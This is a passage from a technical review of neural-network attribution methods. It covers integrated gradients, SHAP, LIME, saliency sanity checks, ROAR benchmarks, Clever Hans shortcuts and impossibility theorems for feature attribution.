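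Invariance is an advantage when studying how an output depends on the inputs, because the answer should be the same for both networks. But it also prevents the method from showing how each network reaches its output. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed the interactions between features or the logic that the network uses.

#### Two unique answers

SHAP and integrated gradients each come with a proof of uniqueness, but they can give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min($x_1$, $x_2$), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output to it. SHAP, with missing features set to 0, attributes half to each feature, because the output stays at 0 unless both are present. Sundararajan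 and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

The proofs don't conflict, because each shows that its method is the only one with certain properties for a particular choice of inputs. SHAP uses only the four combinations of present and absent features, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 3), while integrated gradients uses only the points on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The function $x_1 x_2 / 3$ has the same values as the minimum at those four combinations, so SHAP gives the same answer for both functions. Integrated gradients gives a different answer for $x_1 x_2 / 3$, assigning one half to each feature.

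Good axioms also allow many different explanations. Completeness, for example, gives only one equation for the 3,072 attributions in a small colour image. Wang and colleagues warn that an explanation can satisfy the usual axioms without being meaningful or useful. The randomization tests of 2018 raised that doubt about integrated gradients.

The method's practical record is stronger than this may suggest. It has exposed faults that, like the reliance on header words in the discussion dataset, nobody had planted. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a protein, and found that several atoms in the same molecule got identical attributions although they had different neighbours. This happened because a design flaw made the network treat all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds alike. In another network, which sorted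 questions by the type of answer they needed, the name "charles" was a cue for yes-or-no questions.

### The choices behind the numbers

Each method requires a choice that the final picture or bar chart rarely shows. LIME needs a neighbourhood, SHAP needs a rule for missing features, and integrated gradients needs a baseline. The table shows how these choices affect the results for the function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) at *x* = 2. The LIME results use a version of the method for numerical inputs, with samples at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gradient and LIME rows give slopes, while the other rows give shares of the output.

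| Method | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 0 |
| LIME | narrow neighbourhood, σ = 1 | 0.04 |
| LIME | wide neighbourhood, σ = 3 | 0.19 |
| SHAP | replace a missing *x* with 0 | 1 |
| SHAP | average the output over typical values of *x*: 1, 2 and 3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | baseline of 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | baseline of 1 | 0 |

None of these results is a mistake. If *x* is almost always above 1, as in the second SHAP row, knowing that it is 2 reveals nothing about the output.

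The size of LIME's neighbourhood determines how large a change the explanation describes. A neighbourhood that is too narrow may lie entirely within a flat part of the function, so LIME can't guarantee sensitivity, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out. A straight line may fit badly if the neighbourhood is too wide. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also identifies LIME's random sampling as a source of uncertainty in its explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight.

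SHAP's rule for missing features matters most when features are correlated. Suppose a credit model uses only income, and spending always equals income in the data. Both average 0, and the applicant has a value of 1 for each. One rule fills in a missing income with values from other applicants, regardless of this applicant's spending, so income gets a SHAP value of 1 and spending gets 0. The other rule estimates missing features from the known ones. Spending alone is then enough to determine income and therefore the output, so each feature gets one half, although the model ignores spending.

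*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a long dispute between supporters of the two rules. The first rule involves running the model on applicants who could not exist, such as one with a high income and low spending, and the model may behave erratically on them. The second credits features merely for correlating with features the model uses. The first seems better for an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a particular feature, since it never credits a feature the model ignores. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second rule, but their main approximations assume that features are independent, which amounts to using the first. When features are correlated, the usual software may therefore compute different values from those the paper defines.

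Integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline a pure black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if the network recognises penguins by their black backs. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. The second condition matters because an almost invisibly altered photograph of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then partly reflect the microscope. The researchers mention random noise as an alternative to black, but say that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

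Sarpong and Commey organise these methods around five such choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow, how to sample altered inputs, and what quantity to pass backwards through the network. For the function $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), for example, integrated gradients gives one half to each feature if the reference input is (0, 0). If the reference input is (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second has changed. They argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

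Their survey ends with a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, so that readers can see the assumptions along with the heatmap. This would help them tell whether two explanations conflict or answer different questions. The taxonomy needs to be used with some care, because one of its summary tables lists DeepLIFT's basic rule as implementation-invariant, which the pair of networks above contradicts. A study could also complete the checklist and still publish a misleading explanation, since later work found ways to manipulate LIME and SHAP and proved limits on what attributions can reveal.

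## The 2018 randomization tests: do saliency maps depend on the model?

By 2018, researchers had many methods for making saliency maps and mostly chose between them by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a minimum requirement that doesn't depend on taste. An explanation of a network should change if the network is replaced with a very different one. If a map stays the same after random numbers replace the learned weights, it can't help anyone find problems in those weights.

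One of their examples is a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. They drew a guided backpropagation map for one X-ray, then replaced all the network's weights with random ones and drew the map again. The two maps were practically indistinguishable, so a doctor couldn't have told from the second map that the network's weights were random.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started with the output layer and worked down to the first layer, so that the network gradually lost everything it had learned. In independent randomization, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others, to find out which layers a map depended on. After each step, they compared the new map with the original map for the same image.

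Their other test randomized the training data by shuffling the labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network on the result. The network memorized the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Its weights had been trained, but it had learned nothing general about which images belong to which class. An explanation that looks the same for this network and for one trained on the correct labels therefore can't be about the relationship between images and labels.

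For the weight test, they used Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, and randomized its weights in 17 blocks. They also ran both tests on a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small images of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

They measured how similar two maps were in four ways:

- the rank correlation between the pixels' values, ignoring their signs
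- the same correlation with the signs included
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images
- the correlation between the maps' histograms of gradients, which summarise the edges in each part of a picture

To check that a high value meant something, they compared real maps with random noise. All four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

### Which maps changed

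The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. SmoothGrad maps also changed when the labels were random.

Guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed, whichever layers had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which includes the guided backpropagation image, failed too. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence and would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't know about the shuffling.

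Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, produced maps that kept their shape when the weights were randomized, but the sign of each pixel's value became random. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

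Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals after randomization as the guided backpropagation maps did, so whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on the similarity measure.

### Outlines without a model

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several kinds of saliency maps and found a striking resemblance, especially to those from guided backpropagation and its variants. In a photograph with one large object, most of the edges belong to that object, so viewers who see a crisp outline of a bird may well conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

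Convolution alone can produce edges in a saliency map, even with arbitrary weights. For example, a row of six pixels might have values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, and a filter might compute twice a pixel minus its right-hand neighbour. The filter's outputs are 1, 1, −3, 5 and 5. A ReLU sets the −3 to zero, and the network's score is the sum of the rest. The gradients of the score with respect to the four inner pixels are then 1, −1, 2 and 1. They differ from 1 only at the two pixels on either side of the edge, because the pattern of active ReLUs changes only there. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for a 3 by 3 filter, and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

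Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input also show the object because they multiply by the input. Suppose six pixels have the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 9 and 1. One network has gradients of −2 and 3 for the last two pixels, and another has 1 and −1. The products for those pixels are −18 and 3 for the first network and 9 and −1 for the second, and the other four products are zero for both. The rank correlation between the two maps is −1 with signs, but it rises to 1 with absolute values because both maps then rank the pixels identically.

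This was already disputed earlier that year. In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had made the broader claim that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by their measurements. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, defending their own method, integrated gradients. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black, so with a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns them zero for every network. Even when only half the entries are shared zeros, two otherwise random lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8.

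When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the original and randomized maps fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the same digits by two sets of random numbers gives a correlation of 0.42, so the multiplication accounts for nearly all of the remaining correlation. With signs included, the correlation was zero.

Integrated gradients does depend on the weights, but most of that dependence disappears when a map omits the signs of the attributions. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at pictures rather than numbers, and that researchers need to draw the maps more carefully. They recommend separate colours for positive and negative attributions.

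### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained guided backpropagation's behavior mathematically in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They proved that in a convolutional network with one hidden layer and enough random filters, the method approximately reconstructs the input image, regardless of which class it is meant to explain.

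A patch of two pixels shows why. Let the patch be (1, 0), and let the four filters be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively to the patch, so the ReLU switches off the others. The backward pass multiplies each remaining filter by the signal arriving from above and adds the results. Guided backpropagation allows only positive signals. If both are 1, the sum is (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. In an ordinary gradient, the signals might be 1 and −1, and the sum would be (0, 2), which doesn't resemble the patch. With many random filters, differences among the positive signals even out and the patch reappears, while the gradient's mixed signals produce noise.

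Small filters matter too, because reconstructing a small patch takes fewer filters. In an experiment by Nie and colleagues, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons. The deconvolutional network of 2013 also reconstructed the image, but only with max pooling, and it produced noise without it.

In a trained network the reconstruction is only partial. Early filters in VGG-16 respond mostly to edges, so patches of plain background drop out. What remains is nearly the same for every class, although the missing background makes it look as if the network were concentrating on the object. Replacing the trained weights in the final, fully connected layers with random ones barely changed the map. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur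 hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the problem in several other methods that change the rules of backpropagation, including the most common variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one variant gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Of the eight methods they analysed, only DeepLIFT did not ignore the later layers.

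They say this happens because this LRP variant passes only positive shares of relevance from layer to layer. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance straight down and one third to the other neuron below. If all the relevance starts at the left neuron, the left side has 0.67 of it after one layer, 0.56 after two and 0.52 after three. If it all starts at the right neuron, the left side has 0.48 after three layers. The chosen class sets the starting point, which by then has almost no effect on the result. Negative values can prevent this, and both gradients and DeepLIFT mix positive and negative values.

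*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the reconstruction result to this wider family of methods. It suggests reading such maps as showing the information from the image that the network uses, rather than as scores for pixels. On that reading, the maps may still be useful, but they don't answer the question most users bring to them.

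### Maps that change when the prediction doesn't

A map can also fail in the opposite way, by changing while the network's answer stays the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for imperceptible changes to a photograph that would alter the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, and changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In one case the network still classified the photograph as a trailer truck, but the saliency map now highlighted a cloud above the truck.

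Even after random changes of this size, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000, whether the maps came from the gradient, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. The maps kept their general shape, though, and only the deliberate attacks moved the highlighted region far. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

The maps change mainly because the network's sensitivity can differ sharply between similar inputs. The two-pixel network $3\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ has a gradient of (3, −2) at the point (1.01, 1) and of (0, 1) at (0.99, 1), although its score only falls from 1.03 to 1. Both gradients are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues also say that the maps accurately report the network's sensitivity at each input, and that the sensitivity itself jumps. But such maps are still little help to a doctor deciding where to take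 a biopsy.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the input and the network together so that nothing about the prediction changed at all. Take a single neuron with weights (1, 2), no bias and the input (3, 1). Its output is 3 + 2 = 5. Now add a constant shift of (10, 0) to every input in the dataset, as a different way of encoding pixels might. The input becomes (13, 1). A new bias absorbs the shift:

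$$b_2 = b_1 - w^T m = 0 - (1 \times 10 + 2 \times 0) = -10$$

The output is 13 + 2 − 10, which is still 5.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 1) | (13, 1) |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient-times-input | (3, 2) | (13, 2) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (3, 2) | (13, 2) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted with the data | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |

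Gradient-times-input now attributes most of the output to the first feature, although the two neurons produce the same outputs. Dividing the desired attributions by the weights and subtracting the input even gives a shift that produces a chosen explanation. Kindermans and colleagues used this method to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a handwritten digit.

Their conclusion that many methods are unreliable seems a little too broad. The last two rows of the table differ only in the baseline, and gradient-times-input amounts to assuming a baseline of zero. After the shift, zero no longer stands for an absent feature, so users have to check the baseline against how the data are encoded. A baseline that moves with the data solves the problem for this uniform shift, but a black baseline failed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern. Guided backpropagation passed because its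 result depends on the weights and on which neurons are active, and the shift changes neither.

### Does the verdict depend on the task?

The digit is the only thing to highlight in an MNIST image, so a good map for a trained network will show it, and a map for a random network may show it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that similar maps are therefore weak evidence about the method, and that many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show a single object in the middle.

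They designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image than a random one. In one, they added a shape to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In another, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave a visibly different map for the random one. It passed this version of the test as well as the plain gradient did.

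Yona and Greenfeld's tests refute the idea that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. Nie and colleagues had already found that it depends on the trained convolutional layers, which filter out parts of the image. But in the new tests the same kind of object is always irrelevant, so the early layers could learn to ignore baboons, and a partial reconstruction of the image would then leave them out. The tests therefore don't show that guided backpropagation can explain why a network chose one class over another when both objects affect its choice. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is also limited to example maps that they judged by eye.

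They agree that nobody should debug with a method that is independent of the model, but argue more broadly that the test may be too weak to separate the existing methods once the task is chosen fairly. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) draws a similar conclusion. A failed test shows that a particular combination of method, network and task can produce a convincing map without trained weights, but it doesn't show that the method ignores the weights in general.

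### Does the test reward noise?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the measurements. Several of them had helped develop LRP, one of the methods that Sixt and colleagues had criticised, but their main points don't depend on that. For two patches *A* and *B*, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

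where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and so the whole factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random dots each time would therefore get an almost perfect score for changing. Gradient maps of deep networks are fairly noisy, so part of their good result may come from the noise. This may also be why Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, looked so similar to its original by SSIM.

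Binder and colleagues also point out that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If one neuron in those layers is ten times as active as another, and both get random weights from the same distribution, the more active one still makes the larger contribution about 94% of the time. If the lower layers don't respond to part of an image, such as the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make that part affect the output. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its shape when the upper layers are randomized. In ResNet-34, a network with connections that skip layers, randomizing one layer barely changed the class scores, so the map had little reason to change.

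To check the test against other evidence, they covered the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than the gradient-based methods. The table includes these results alongside the others, but its LRP row is only a rough guide because the studies used different variants.

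| Method | Random weights | Constant shift | Covering regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | passes | passes | worse |
| Integrated gradients | passes only with signs | depends on the baseline | worse |
| Guided backpropagation | fails on ordinary tasks | passes | better |
| LRP | common variants fail | fails | better |

No method does well in every column, possibly because the tests measure different things. Covering the object usually lowers the score, so a map that finds the object can do well in the last column even if it would be the same for any other class. Binder and colleagues argue that covering regions, although it produces unnatural images, at least tests the network people want to use rather than one with random weights.

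### A reason to reject, not to trust

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model changes. They want researchers to use the test only to check whether the explanation changes at all, and to stop ranking methods by how much it changes. I think this yes-or-no reading also fits the original paper best, since Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as checks to run before using a method.

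The test still counts against guided backpropagation when read as a yes-or-no check. A map that hardly responds to the final layers can't show why the network predicted one class rather than another, because those layers determine the prediction. Proofs by Nie and colleagues and by Sixt and colleagues reach the same conclusion without relying on SSIM or visual inspection. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still use guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails.

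Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. Random dots would pass, and a gradient map that changes with the weights may still mislead someone about what the network relies on. A method that passes on one network and dataset may also fail on another, as the experiments with paired pictures showed. But the weight test requires no retraining, so anyone who plans to rely on saliency maps can run it on their own network and images, keeping the signs of the attributions.

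## What attributions tell a user: hidden cues, human studies and impossibility results

The best evidence that attributions can teach people something new about a model comes from a horse classifier, which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*.

They compared a deep network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically. Both were tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well. But on some photographs, the relevance maps made with LRP highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network and the lower left corner for the other classifier. That corner contained a source tag crediting the photograph, and about a fifth of the horse photographs had one. Test accuracy couldn't expose the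 classifier's reliance on the tag, because tags appeared throughout the collection, including in the test photographs.

The researchers then edited some photographs to confirm their suspicion. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction of "horse" but barely affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". This kind of behaviour is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans read the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

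A text tag is an easy cue to notice because it is small and has nothing to do with horses, but the deep network used a less obvious one. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat this as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the cue when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only with SpRAy, a program that groups similar maps within a class. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs, SpRAy produced four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright photographs, tags on wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

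### Cues that nobody suspects

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know which cue to look for. The researchers added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if it predicted that class for more than 85% of images from other classes once the cue was added to them. For a normal model, this rate had to stay below 10% for all three cues.

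They then made saliency maps for images with the tag and compared them with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The table gives the average similarity (SSIM) for gradient maps, where 1 means identical.

| | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal model | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The maps mark the tag almost as strongly when the model ignores it as when it uses it, and slightly more strongly in the dog photographs. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, which is why the edited Ferrari mattered so much in the horse case. All the attribution methods did poorly at detecting the blurred background, even when researchers knew about it.

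Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps for such images and concluded that users couldn't detect the problem from the maps. The evidence is strongest for guided backpropagation, whose maps had a similarity of 0.75 on hand X-rays. For the gradient, the similarity was only 0.37, which they treat as weak, so those maps differed. But the conclusion seems right, since a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image and most users have no normal model to compare with.

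The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate a dog breed classifier. A rating of 1 meant they would definitely not recommend using it, and 5 meant they definitely would. Some participants received a warning about possible cues. These are the median ratings of the model that relied on a cue:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
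| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but a median rating of 3 isn't a rejection. People who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, so those images didn't help them tell the models apart. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes, so it can't find a cue that nobody has thought of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, scores explanations differently and argues that some may detect unknown cues.

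### Removing pixels and retraining

Most models don't have a planted cue, so researchers need another way to check an attribution. They can delete the highest-ranked pixels and see whether accuracy falls, but it may fall because the network wasn't trained on images altered this way. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from unfamiliar images and not from lost information.

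Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), has three steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked share with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Removing the pixels that a good ranking places highest should remove the useful information and make accuracy fall sharply. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and compared the methods with a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network. The results below are for Food 101, a dataset of photographs of dishes, with 90% of the pixels removed.

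| Ranking | Accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 84.54% |
| Random | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 69.58% |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.69% |
| Gradient | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.87% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.34% |

Removing the 90% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, while removing random pixels lowered it by about 16. This poor result is partly due to how the ranking handled signs. It ran from the most positive value to the most negative, so pixels with strongly negative values counted as the least important and stayed in the image. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values first, so that only their size mattered, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did slightly better than random. The 2013 saliency maps had already used absolute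 values. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, did much better than all three.

ROAR also tests a different network from the one that produced the attributions. Suppose a horse classifier uses only the source tag, and a faithful map highlights only the tag. After researchers remove the tag, a new network can learn to recognise the horse, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant source of information is removed, and they remove different shares of the pixels partly for this reason.

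The shape of the removed area matters too. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show that a new network reached 70.99% accuracy when half of each bird photograph was removed as random pixels, but only 28.15% when half was removed as one random rectangle. Neither method uses information about the model. Blurring an attribution map makes it select more compact areas and improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

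They also give a simple example of how a score can improve while the explanation gets worse. Images have two pixels, and the correct label always equals the first. Some maps highlight the first pixel and others the second, depending on the model. Replacing them all with a map that always highlights the first pixel leaves maps that contain no information about the model. The score still improves, because removing the highlighted pixel now always removes the information that determines the label. SmoothGrad-Squared may owe part of its success to the same effect, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects.

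### Comparing maps with doctors

In medicine, saliency maps can also be judged against the signs of disease that experts mark on a scan. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a paper on diagnosing glaucoma, summarises an earlier comparison of seven saliency methods on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

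As in the example of ships and water, such a mismatch doesn't prove that the maps are wrong. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. But a map that points elsewhere doesn't help a doctor find the disease, whatever the reason.

Tests of faithfulness can also disagree with human judgement. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept only the highest-ranked parts of chest X-rays and measured how well the network's prediction recovered. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than a random selection (0.683), although its maps had looked more focused than those of higher-scoring methods. The paper took this as a reason to use the score cautiously, but it could equally be a reason to distrust the focused maps, and the experiment can't show which interpretation is correct.

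### A biased classifier that looks harmless

The altered inputs that LIME and SHAP feed to a model often describe people unlike anyone real. A dishonest developer can exploit this, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrate in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They trained a detector to recognise the altered inputs and built a classifier with two parts:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

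In one case, *f* labelled defendants as likely to reoffend purely because they were African-American, while ψ used features unrelated to race. The classifier therefore discriminated against real defendants, but the LIME and SHAP explanations mostly reflected ψ and made the classifier look harmless. Results were similar for a classifier that sorted communities by crime rate using only race, and for one that assessed loan applicants using only gender. The design resembles the deceptive unit of Geirhos and colleagues, which switched between two pathways depending on whether it received a photograph.

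An auditor could still catch this developer without any explanation method, by comparing the decisions for real African-American defendants with those for everyone else. The attack is more worrying where regulators accept a feature-importance chart instead of such a comparison.

### One attribution, two behaviours

Attributions can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, and both SHAP and integrated gradients have them. The first is completeness, one of the axioms for integrated gradients:

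$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature *j*, and μ is the baseline, either a single input or a distribution of inputs. The second property is that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The paper calls this linearity, though it differs slightly from the integrated gradients axiom of the same name.

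With one feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution. Take an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, so that the attribution is *f*(1) − *f*(0). The table compares three functions:

| Function | Attribution at *x* = 1 | Output if *x* rises from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | rises from 1 to 1.1 |
| 4*x* up to *x* = 0.5, then 3 − 2*x* | 1 | falls from 1 to 0.8 |
| 1 − *x* up to *x* = 0.5, then *x* | 0 | rises from 1 to 1.1 |

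Suppose *x* is an applicant's income and the output is a credit score. The first two models give the same attribution, but a higher income raises the score under one and lowers it under the other. The first and third models behave identically near this applicant but give different attributions. Both results occur because the attributions depend on how the function behaves far from this applicant, between the baseline and the input.

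The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, a rich enough class of models, such as ReLU networks of moderate size, contains a model with both. This is because one can change the function far from the input until the difference from the baseline gives that attribution.

Now suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours, *A* or *B*, a model has within some distance of the input. For example, *A* might be "rises with income" and *B* "falls with income". The user looks at the attribution and picks one, perhaps with the help of a coin. Let $p_A$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that behave like *A*, and define $p_B$ in the same way. The theorem says that

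$$p_A + p_B \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, and always answering *A* gives 1 + 0 = 1. No rule for reading the attribution can beat these guesses in the worst case. (The paper writes this as specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.)

#### How much the theorem matters in practice

The worst case could be rare among the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For a family of simple functions, $ax^n - x$ with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the function at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could identify which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad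 and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

The image results are less persuasive than the others because each feature was a single pixel, and few people who look at a saliency map want to know what would happen if one pixel became slightly brighter. However, the theorem extends to groups of features.

Researchers do draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on survival. The theorem may not strictly apply, since it requires features with more than a few possible values and a rule is either in force or not, but the inference is still unsafe. If an output is 1 when exactly one of two rules is in force and 0 otherwise, both rules together give an output of 0. Each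 rule raises the output by 1 if added first and lowers it by 1 if added second, so both Shapley values are zero, even though dropping either rule would raise the output to 1.

Some questions remain answerable:

- If the model is linear, the usual attribution methods all recover its behaviour.
- The gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change, wherever it exists.
- For larger changes, the user can make the change and run the model again.

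Direct queries can even come with a guarantee. Suppose the output is either always zero or somewhere at least ε within a distance δ of the input, and it can't change faster than a rate *L*. An effect of that size can't hide in a very narrow interval, so *n* random queries detect it with a probability of at least

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

If the fraction is 0.1, 44 queries are enough for 99%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this works better for a loan application than for a photograph. In one example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues had to run the model about 20,000 times to detect more than 90% of effects.

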